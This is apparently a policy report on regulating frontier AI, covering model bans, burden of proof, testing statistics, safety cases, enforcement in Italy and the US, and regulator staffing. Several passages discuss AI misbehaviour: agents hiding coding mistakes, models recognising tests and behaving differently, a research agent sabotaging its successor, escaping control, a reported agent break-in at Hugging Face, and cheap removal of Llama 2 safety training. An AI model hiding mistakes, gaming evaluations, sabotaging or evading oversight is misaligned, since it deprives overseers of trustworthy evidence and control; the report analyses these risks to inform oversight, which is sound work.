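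The Trump administration used one of those powers on 12 June 2026, when it applied export controls to Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and forbade the company to give foreign nationals access. To comply, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock notes that the law behind the order was not designed for AI and that Anthropic had no chance to contest the order beforehand. The government can therefore block a model even without a formal approval process.

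### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Safety advocates argued that the October draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, observed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The draft would let no other agency suspend a model, and would bar state courts and legislatures from doing so over catastrophic risk.

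The evaluators drew as much criticism. They could certify themselves, and the company under evaluation could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bullock told critics of the draft to expect auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Suppose Larkfield's safeguards are inadequate, and each of five evaluators independently has a 20 percent chance of missing the problem. If a regulator assigns one at random, Larkfield has a 20 percent chance of passing. If Larkfield can find out in advance how each would judge it and choose among them, its chance of passing rises to 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵).

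Anthropic had described this danger in June. In its framework, it suggested that an agency rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, who would be paid from a common industry fund. The October draft did not even let the Department of Commerce set standards for evaluators.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces the company's answer. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard. Cimino compared the process to the way courts handle urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government could never use the power. Cimino also said that the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.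 Anthropic promised to rewrite the clauses that override state laws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that in December the chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted not having read the text and said the team had gone beyond its task.

Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace safety because a frontier model could do permanent damage on a scale a factory could not. On this view, the government has to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company.

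The workplace law also gives the government more power than Cimino's comparison might suggest, because a federal court can issue an emergency order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer, although the order lasts at most five days. A similar rule for AI would let the government stop a release while a judge heard both sides. Anthropic's June framework included an option like this, in which an emergency restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This option would meet most of the critics' objection that courts are too slow, while limiting what an abusive official could do.

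### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines whether a model may be released when the evidence is unclear, as it usually will be for a new model. Suppose the evidence leaves a 30 percent chance that Larkfield's model could help someone start a pandemic. Larkfield may release the model if the government must prove that it is more likely than not to be dangerous, but not if Larkfield must show that the chance is small.

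A standard of "more likely than not" makes sense when wrongly delaying a release and wrongly allowing it would cost about the same, which isn't the case here. If a week's delay costs Larkfield and its customers $100 million, and the harm would cost $10 billion, the delay is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of that harm by more than 1 percentage point.

American chemicals law shows how a heavy burden on the government can block a safety rule. A 1976 act required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a chemical already on sale posed an unreasonable risk, and then to choose the least burdensome remedy. The agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, although nobody seriously doubted that asbestos caused cancer. Congress rewrote the law in 2016, and new chemicals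 now need a finding from the agency before they can go on sale.

Drug law requires manufacturers to show through trials that a new medicine is safe and effective. Trials work for this because a drug affects similar patients in roughly the same way. An AI developer would find it much harder to prove that a general-purpose model will never do serious harm in any of the millions of ways people use it. Putting the whole burden of proof on developers could therefore amount to a ban, unless the law sets a standard they can meet.

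A law could divide the burden of proof between the developer and the government. The developer would have to prove facts within its control, such as that testers had full access and that its safeguards work as described. If the developer met those requirements, the government would need evidence of a specific danger to block the model, but not proof that a catastrophe was imminent. This is close to the list of violations in Anthropic's June framework, if the agency could also rely on its own tests.

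### What tests can show

Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. A single success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, such as how often a coding agent hides a mistake, so they require many trials.

Suppose Larkfield's agent completes 10,000 independent trials without hiding a mistake. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is

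(1 − *p*)^10,000

The highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent. Solving for *p* gives about 0.0003, or 0.03 percent. (A shortcut for any large number of trials without failure is to divide three by the number of trials.) If customers use the agent 100 million times a day, the tests are consistent with up to 30,000 mistakes a day.

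The true number could be far lower, even zero. But Larkfield would need about 300 million trials without a failure to show with the same confidence that the agent hides at most one mistake a day. A regulator might accept the 0.03 percent limit if hidden mistakes mostly waste a programmer's afternoon, but that limit would be useless for a failure that could kill a million people.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose Larkfield's 10,000 trials consist of 50 situations, each worded in 200 slightly different ways, and the agent behaves the same way whatever the wording. Larkfield then has only 50 independent trials, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03 percent to 5.8 percent. Attackers can raise the failure rate further by searching for the inputs most likely to cause a failure. A good report would therefore include the number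 of failures, how the testers chose the trials, and how hard they tried to break the safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also misleading if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it may be under test *evaluation awareness*. Awareness alone doesn't invalidate a result, because a model could consider the possibility and dismiss it, or conclude that it is being tested and act as it would have otherwise.

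In the worst case, though, evaluation awareness would greatly weaken the evidence from testing. Suppose Larkfield's agent suspects a test in 96 percent of the 10,000 trials and always behaves well in those trials. Only the other 400 are then evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. With no failures in those 400, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.75 percent, which would allow about 750,000 failures a day if the agent never suspected a test in real use.

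But if the agent were equally suspicious in real use, the original trials would represent its behaviour there quite well. A regulator therefore needs to know how often a model suspects it is being tested, both in evaluations and in ordinary work, and whether it behaves differently when it does.

Car regulators faced the same problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran their full pollution controls only in the laboratory. After the scandal, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would also test cars in conditions drivers could expect in normal use, and in 2017 the European Union began requiring road tests for new models.

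Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise emissions tests, so prosecutors could prove deception. A law that only punished developers for deceiving testers would not cover an AI model that had learned to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Release rules should therefore also treat test results that don't represent the model's normal behaviour as missing evidence, regardless of who is at fault.

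The closest equivalent to a road test is to watch how a model behaves in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats monitoring during use as part of oversight, along with audits before deployment and investigations after incidents. A regulator could let Larkfield release its agent to 1 percent of users first. If those users ran it a million times a day, three days without a failure would lower the upper limit on its failure rate to one in a million, or up to 100 failures a day after full release.

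A limited release works as a test only if Larkfield notices the failures and society can tolerate a few of them. It gives good evidence about an agent that hides coding mistakes, but it's a poor way to find out whether a model would try to escape human control. In that case, the first failure might be the catastrophe that the release rules were meant to prevent.

### Safety cases and a ceiling on risk

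Engineers in other industries address the risk of rare disasters by writing a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain what could go wrong, what would prevent it and why those precautions should work.

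Larkfield's safety case for its research agent might claim that the agent is unlikely to sabotage the company's next model during the coming month. Larkfield could estimate a 10 percent chance that the agent tries, a 20 percent chance that monitoring misses the attempt, and a 25 percent chance that an unnoticed attempt succeeds. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.5 percent. If monitoring would miss every attempt, the risk is 2.5 percent. Estimating each step separately makes it clear which number matters and what evidence would change it.

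The AI Futures Project would use such arguments to enforce a limit on risk. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them as much access to each frontier company as an employee has. They would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a specific future period. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below the limit, for example 1 percent a month.

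The group chose that figure by working backwards from a total risk. It started from the worked example that Gan's model borrows, in which 18 months of full-speed development carry a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers that to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It then divided the remaining risk among three frontier companies. If each company runs a 1 percent risk per month for 18 months, the total is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42 percent. The early months would probably be safer, so the group would set the maximum for any single month somewhat higher than the average.

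The total risk depends heavily on the number of companies and months. With ten companies instead of three, the same 1 percent ceiling allows a total risk of 84 percent. If the rules slow development so that it takes 30 months, the total for three companies is 60 percent. Keeping it at 40 percent would require lowering the ceiling to about 0.57 percent. A regulator would do better to limit the total risk and divide it among companies, although each new company would then shrink the others' shares.

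Even a 1 percent monthly risk is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 percent monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the result would be much worse than a plane crash. Yet the group thinks companies might struggle to stay below 1 percent. To do so, they might need plans for a training run that produced a much more capable model than expected, and assessors would need confidence that managers would follow those plans.

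A risk ceiling is attractive because it targets what the government wants to reduce. If Larkfield caught a model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, a limit on research compute would slow Larkfield down but let it keep using the model, whereas a risk ceiling would give it a reason to withdraw the model. A risk ceiling would also reward the company for choosing a design whose reasoning people could read, even if it was less efficient, and let the company move faster when it had strong evidence of safety.

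Nobody can measure the risk directly. Suppose three assessors put Larkfield's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 4 percent. If their estimates are weighted equally, the average is 1.6 percent and Larkfield breaks the law, but if the weights are 50, 40 and 10 percent, the average is 0.7 percent and it complies. A year without a catastrophe would hardly settle who was right, because it has a 98 percent chance of happening if the lowest estimate is correct and a 61 percent chance if the highest is. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can rely on millions of flights and on engineers who test parts until they break.

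A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. AI companies would have far more money at stake, and the AI Futures Project expects them to press assessors hard for a favourable result. It also warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute limit that applied equally to everyone.

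For these reasons, a numerical risk ceiling is too uncertain to be the only rule, or to support heavy penalties when a company narrowly exceeds it. The specific claims in a safety case are easier to enforce. If Larkfield's case depends on monitoring every action its research agent takes, an auditor can check whether the monitoring is running. If it isn't, a court could find that Larkfield had broken its own conditions without deciding whether the monthly risk was 0.7 percent or 1.6 percent.

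## Keeping a forbidden system out of use

Suppose a regulator finds that Larkfield's new chatbot helps people design pathogens, and forbids anyone to use it. Larkfield runs the chatbot on its own chips, so one order to the company could end all use, including by its researchers. If Larkfield were abroad or refused to comply, the regulator would have to turn to other companies that users depend on.

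| Who receives the order | What the order can stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | All use on the developer's own systems, including internal deployment | Use of copies that other people hold |
| Cloud host | Running the model on the host's chips | Use on the developer's own chips or with a host abroad |
| App store | New downloads and updates | Use through the website or an installed app |
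| Payment firm | Paid subscriptions | Free use |
| Internet provider | Ordinary connections from inside the country | Connections that users disguise as foreign |
| Business user | Use in that company's products or offices | Everyone else's use |

### Three orders in Italy

Between 2023 and 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the companies behind three chatbots to stop serving people in Italy. The orders relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, rather than on an AI law. Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR lets an authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so a company banned from processing their data has to stop serving them.

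The Garante issued its ChatGPT order on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach, and OpenAI cut off Italian users itself. The authority conditionally suspended the order on 11 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reports that the service returned on 28 April, after about four weeks. By then OpenAI had added a privacy notice, an age check and a way for users to keep their data out of training.

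The fine that followed achieved much less. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

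The Garante blocked Replika, a companion chatbot from the American company Luka, on 2 February 2023, mainly because of risks to children. Luka closed the app and the website to people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) records that the authority conditionally suspended the block on 22 June, but the service was still closed on 14 July, more than five months after the order.

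A child could pass Luka's new age checks by giving a false date of birth. A child who gave a true date would have to wait 24 hours before trying again, and a user who mentioned being under 18 in conversation would have to enter a date of birth again. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million for its conduct before the block, and Luka appealed. According to Garante Privacy's *AI*, a press release from that May, the age checks then in use were still deficient in several respects. A regulator that lifts a block in return for changes should therefore test those changes before the service reopens.

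DeepSeek was harder to block because it denied that the GDPR applied to it. The Garante asked the Chinese company about its chatbot on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and had removed its app from Italian stores. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately, but did not fine it. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that the website still worked that day and existing users could still log in.

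At least a month later, Italians could still use the DeepSeek website and any app they had already installed, Longo found in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers, but it could not order providers to block DeepSeek. Italian law let other authorities order blocks for pirated football and illegal betting, but it let no authority do so for privacy violations.

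Later accounts disagree about whether the ban lasted. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial intelligence* reports that DeepSeek returned after making changes and commitments on data protection, while the Cross-Border Data Forum wrote in March 2026 that the ban continued and had effectively excluded DeepSeek from Italy.

The second account is hard to reconcile with the conduct of Italy's competition authority, which negotiated how DeepSeek should serve Italians after another Italian authority had ordered the company to stop processing their data. The competition authority investigated DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly that its answers could be false, and asked how many Italians used its models. It closed the case on 16 December 2025 by accepting the company's commitments, according to Mondaq's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise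 namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that these included an Italian version of the chatbot.

OpenAI and Luka blocked their own services in Italy because they wanted to return to the Italian market. The Garante's order could not close the website of a company that didn't want to return. A law that forbids an AI system should therefore give the regulator power over app stores, cloud hosts and internet providers from the start, so that it doesn't have to rely on their voluntary help.

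### How people got round the ChatGPT block

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured what Italians did in the first week of the ChatGPT block. They used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened without the block, and compared Italy with that estimate. Searches about VPNs, which can make a connection appear to come from another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale of relative interest on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week.

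Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one, so the researchers also counted users of Tor, a free network that hides where a connection comes from. The number of people using its unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognise and block, rose by about 9 percent, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. The study did not measure how many people regained access to ChatGPT.

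The block may also have disrupted work. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of their software fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people lost time looking for a way round the block. But other measures of output did not fall significantly. A larger study by the same researchers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

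How much these workarounds matter depends on the purpose of the ban. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and a block stops 95 percent of them. If the chatbot gives bad medical advice to everyone equally, the block prevents 95 percent of the harm. If the danger comes from 20 users who want to build a weapon, all 20 may be among the 50,000 who make the effort to get around the block.

### State limits on therapy and companion chatbots

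American states can also try to make companies withdraw a service. In Illinois, the department that licenses therapists can investigate complaints about AI therapy and fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states that banned AI therapy, while others had changed nothing while they waited for the law to become clearer.

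New York and California regulate companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, without banning them. Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's attorney general enforces its law, while California lets people sue if a violation injures them. Private lawsuits don't depend on an agency having time to act, but they can be brought only after someone has been injured.

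States can also use older laws. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, under the state's consumer-protection and privacy laws. The company had already barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after bereaved families sued it. As in Italy, the company changed its product long before any court reached a final judgment.

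### Models that anyone can download

All these orders work best when the developer holds the only copy of the model. An open-weight model is a set of files, and once people have downloaded them, the developer can't switch the model off. In 2023, Meta began sharing its language model LLaMA with approved researchers only. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta had some copies taken down, but people who had already downloaded the model kept it and passed it on.

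A regulator can order popular websites to remove a forbidden model, and companies to stop offering it to customers. Both orders would reduce casual use. But the regulator first has to recognise the model, and anyone can rename it in seconds. Websites often identify files by a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one of a model's billions of weights changes the hash, even though the model behaves the same.

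Comparing the weights themselves is more reliable. If somebody trains Larkfield's model a little further, most of its weights stay close to the originals, and an inspector with both files can usually see that one came from the other. This is harder if somebody has merged several models or trained one for much longer, and impossible if the inspector can only talk to the model through a website. The inspector could then ask questions that the original answers in unusual ways, but whoever runs the copy can train it to answer differently.

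Altering a model can also remove its safeguards. In 2023, researchers at Palisade Research undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If a regulator allows an open-weight release because the model refuses dangerous requests, it should expect people to make versions that don't refuse them.

A forbidden model is somewhat harder to use if it is large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. But it can run on eight AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which rent for $16 an hour in total at $2 per chip-hour. A cloud host could refuse to run a forbidden model, but it would have to pick out the customer running one from thousands of others who rent eight chips for ordinary work.

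Open-weight models matter partly because they are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the lag was about three months on average. In December 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind.

If downloadable models lag closed ones by six months, a government that banned a closed model in June for a dangerous ability could expect a downloadable model with the same ability by December. It could forbid domestic developers from releasing one, but not foreign developers. The ban would still give hospitals, banks and software companies six months to prepare, which may be worthwhile even if the ability then becomes available to everyone.

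### Distillation

A forbidden system's abilities can also reappear through distillation, when a developer trains another model on its answers. The new model has different weights, and perhaps a different design, so comparing the two models' files would not reveal where its abilities came from.

Collecting the answers can be cheap. At $10 per million tokens (words or word fragments), a million answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $10,000. If the buyer spreads the questions over 1,000 accounts, each account sends only 1,000, no more than a busy customer might send. Larkfield could look for accounts that send similar questions or share a payment source. But if the regulator later bans Larkfield's model, the ban does nothing about answers that somebody has already bought.

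Distillation copies only what the answers contain. If Larkfield's model refuses every question about pathogens, a buyer's new model can't learn directly from its answers how to make them. The new model may still learn general skills in biology or programming, without learning when to refuse.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that July.

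Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped these companies. A US official told Reuters in November that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and the two sides have opposite interests in the answer. If distillation is only one factor, stopping it entirely would lengthen the lag but not prevent restricted abilities from reappearing.

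### When a compute limit stops working

A government could instead try to stop anyone from training a forbidden system by monitoring every large collection of AI chips. This becomes harder as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, call the level at which a policy stops being effective its *enforcement breaking point*. They wrote about international agreements, which would have to prevent people from using monitored chips to break the rules, bring all new chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that are hidden.

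The search for hidden chips will probably fail first, because inspectors can find a hidden facility only if something reveals it, and small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Inspectors can watch a known data centre and, as a last resort, cut its power. New chips are fairly easy to track because very few companies can make the most advanced ones or their main components.

Koopmanschap and Barten measure a facility's size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. A facility with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually see. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. At 100, the facility fits in a 12-metre container. They therefore estimate that satellite detection becomes unreliable below roughly 10,000, if nobody is deliberately hiding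 the facility. This figure rests on a single analysis, in which a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

Larger facilities can escape detection if their owners deliberately hide them. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody could rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

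A compute limit can become ineffective within a few years. With chips like Larkfield's, a 1,000-chip facility would need almost eight years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of improvement, training an equally capable model 27 months later would take only about 10²⁵ operations, which the same facility could complete in about 290 days. Lowering the legal limit to 10²⁵ would make that training illegal, but it would not make the training easier to detect.

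A country can search its own territory more thoroughly than foreign inspectors could. It can demand electricity records, building permits and sales invoices, fly over any site and question employees. If the records showed 2,000 sites each drawing a steady megawatt, 40 inspectors who each visited one site a week could see them all in about a year. The domestic breaking point for hidden chips could therefore be well below 10,000, though probably not as low as 100, because a 100-chip facility uses about as much power as one mid-size business, and there are millions of those. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical limits, but warrant requirements, trade secret protections and the cost of inspections could stop a domestic regulator before it reaches those limits.

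A single country is worse placed to control the supply of chips. The essential manufacturers are spread across Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so no one government can inspect them all. A developer can also rent chips abroad without importing any hardware. A national limit would therefore have to cover domestic companies' use of foreign chips, and the regulator would need evidence from foreign hosts that had no duty to provide it.

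These figures are for training a new model, and running an existing one takes far less compute. A forbidden trillion-parameter model that people have already downloaded needs only eight chips to run, too few for any of these methods to detect.

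## Giving a regulator the staff, access and information it needs

The European Union has about 40 people overseeing the safety of the most advanced AI models, and they have to read developers' reports, test models and prepare cases for court. A regulator with too few people, or with no right to look inside companies, has to rely on what companies tell it.

### Who enforces the rules today

The European Commission's AI Office has the broadest powers over frontier developers, and gained them on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how these powers escalate. The office can first demand documents. If those are not enough, or if its panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself and require access to it, including the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in the extreme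 case, withdraw the model from the EU market.

The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said in July that the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Other counts differ slightly. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts the safety unit at more than 40, based on a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology.

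Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU AI Office's compliance and safety teams together have 72. Placing five people permanently inside each of eight frontier developers would take 40 staff, more than the whole safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

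Outside experts and contractors fill part of the gap. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The office also planned to pay contractors €9.08 million to help it assess dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, enforce most of the AI Act's other rules, including the bans on particular uses. Member states had to name these authorities by August 2025, but 19 of the 27 missed the deadline, according to VinciWorks' *AI regulation in Europe*. Finland became the first country with fully working enforcement powers in January 2026. Ireland may end up with eight AI regulators and Latvia with as many as 17. Courts can apply the Act even where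 no authority exists, but a worker whose employer illegally monitors their emotions would then have to pay for a lawyer instead of filing a complaint.

A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moves some of this work to Brussels. As Christoph describes the proposal, the AI Office alone would supervise any AI system, such as a chatbot, whose developer also built the underlying model. The European Parliament's summary of the amended text says the Commission will allocate adequate resources, but the office's current staff of 145 would initially have more work.

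American enforcers have narrower powers.

| Body | What it enforces | How it can get information |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models | Compulsory documents and model access |
| National authorities in the EU | The AI Act's banned uses and most rules on AI systems | Compulsory documents, and source code in some cases |
| California's attorney general | SB 53 | Subpoenas and lawsuits |
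| New York's office under the RAISE Act | Disclosure duties, from 1 January 2027 | Developers' filings and incident reports |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | No binding rules | Voluntary agreements with developers |

California's SB 53 splits the regulator's job between two offices. Developers send incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal deployment to the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. SB 53 gives neither office the power to test a model or place an auditor in a company, so the attorney general depends heavily on the developer's own account when deciding whether to sue.

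New York is putting its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and charges them for the cost. Charging AI developers too would protect the office from cuts in general spending. The department has long experience of examining companies that are reluctant to share their records, but much less experience of testing AI models.

CAISI has technical staff but can test only what developers agree to show it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI argues that Congress should strengthen CAISI and that states should leave "highly technical reviews" to federal experts. There is a good case for this, since each state would struggle to hire its own team of model testers. But until Congress gives CAISI the power to compel access, states that followed OpenAI's advice would be relying on developers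 to agree to technical review.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to enforce an AI rule with a small staff and little inside information. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Since July 2023, an employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

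The audit's central number is the *impact ratio*, the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

Very few employers published audit results or notices to candidates. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found results from five companies. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

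The figures don't establish that about 95 percent of these employers were breaking the law, because some used no such software and others may have used it but decided that the law did not apply to them. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

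The law applies to an employer that gives a software score 40 percent of the weight in its decisions and gives experience and education 30 percent each. If the employer changes the weights to 33 percent for the score, 33 for experience and 34 for education, the law no longer applies, although the software may reject nearly the same people. The employer chooses the weights, decides whether they make the law apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls this "unfettered discretion". An employer with a poor ratio has another reason to use that discretion, because a rejected applicant could cite a published audit in a discrimination lawsuit.

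When an employer posts no audit, an outsider can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or isn't covered by it, a problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title. The missing audits therefore gave the city very little to act on.

The city also missed problems that it could have found. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of these may have had innocent explanations, but a shortage of companies to inspect can't explain the gap, because the agency had already examined all 32.

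The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency did little checking on its own initiative. It therefore depended on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, especially if the employer has posted no notice. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

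More staff would not have fixed the rule itself. A better rule would require every large employer to file a short statement of whether it uses hiring software and, if it claims an exemption, why. An employer would then breach the rule by not filing, which a clerk could spot, or by filing a false statement, which an inspector could prove. The same approach would suit frontier AI. Every company whose compute spending exceeds a set threshold could be required to declare which of its models a deployment restriction covers and justify each exclusion.

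According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, so two auditors could follow the rules and reach different results.

### What each source of information misses

A regulator of frontier AI could learn about a company from its reports, inspections, auditors who work inside it, whistleblowers, and the cloud companies that rent out chips. Suppose Larkfield does four things that the regulator would want to know about. The table gives rough judgments of how likely each source is to reveal each one.

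| What happens at Larkfield | Company reports | Inspections | Embedded auditors | Whistleblowers | Cloud records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It reports capability training as customer service | Very unlikely | Possible | Likely | Likely | Likely if it rents the chips |
| Its researchers use a new model during the waiting period | Very unlikely | Possible | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| It runs a large training job on rented foreign chips | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Likely if the host has to report |
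| Its model has a dangerous ability that nobody there has noticed | Very unlikely | Possible, with testing | Possible, with testing | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

Company reports are the regulator's cheapest source of information and can cover everything the company knows. They are most reliable for facts the company has no reason to hide. The Next Web reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei complained that European legislators "learned of it from a corporate blog". OpenAI did disclose the break-in, but it chose when to do so and which details to include.

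Inspectors can check a company's account against its records and systems, but if Larkfield has two weeks' warning, it can move or rename a project. Inspectors also need enough access to make these checks. The Next Web reports that in the months before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office's new powers should help it get access, but its staff still need to know what to ask for.

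Embedded auditors would learn the most, but they may grow too close to the people they inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept resident inspectors at operating power plants, and it rotates them between sites for that reason. Banking regulators have also had trouble keeping examiners independent. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner working inside Goldman Sachs, who said her superiors had pressed for a softer finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without a trial.

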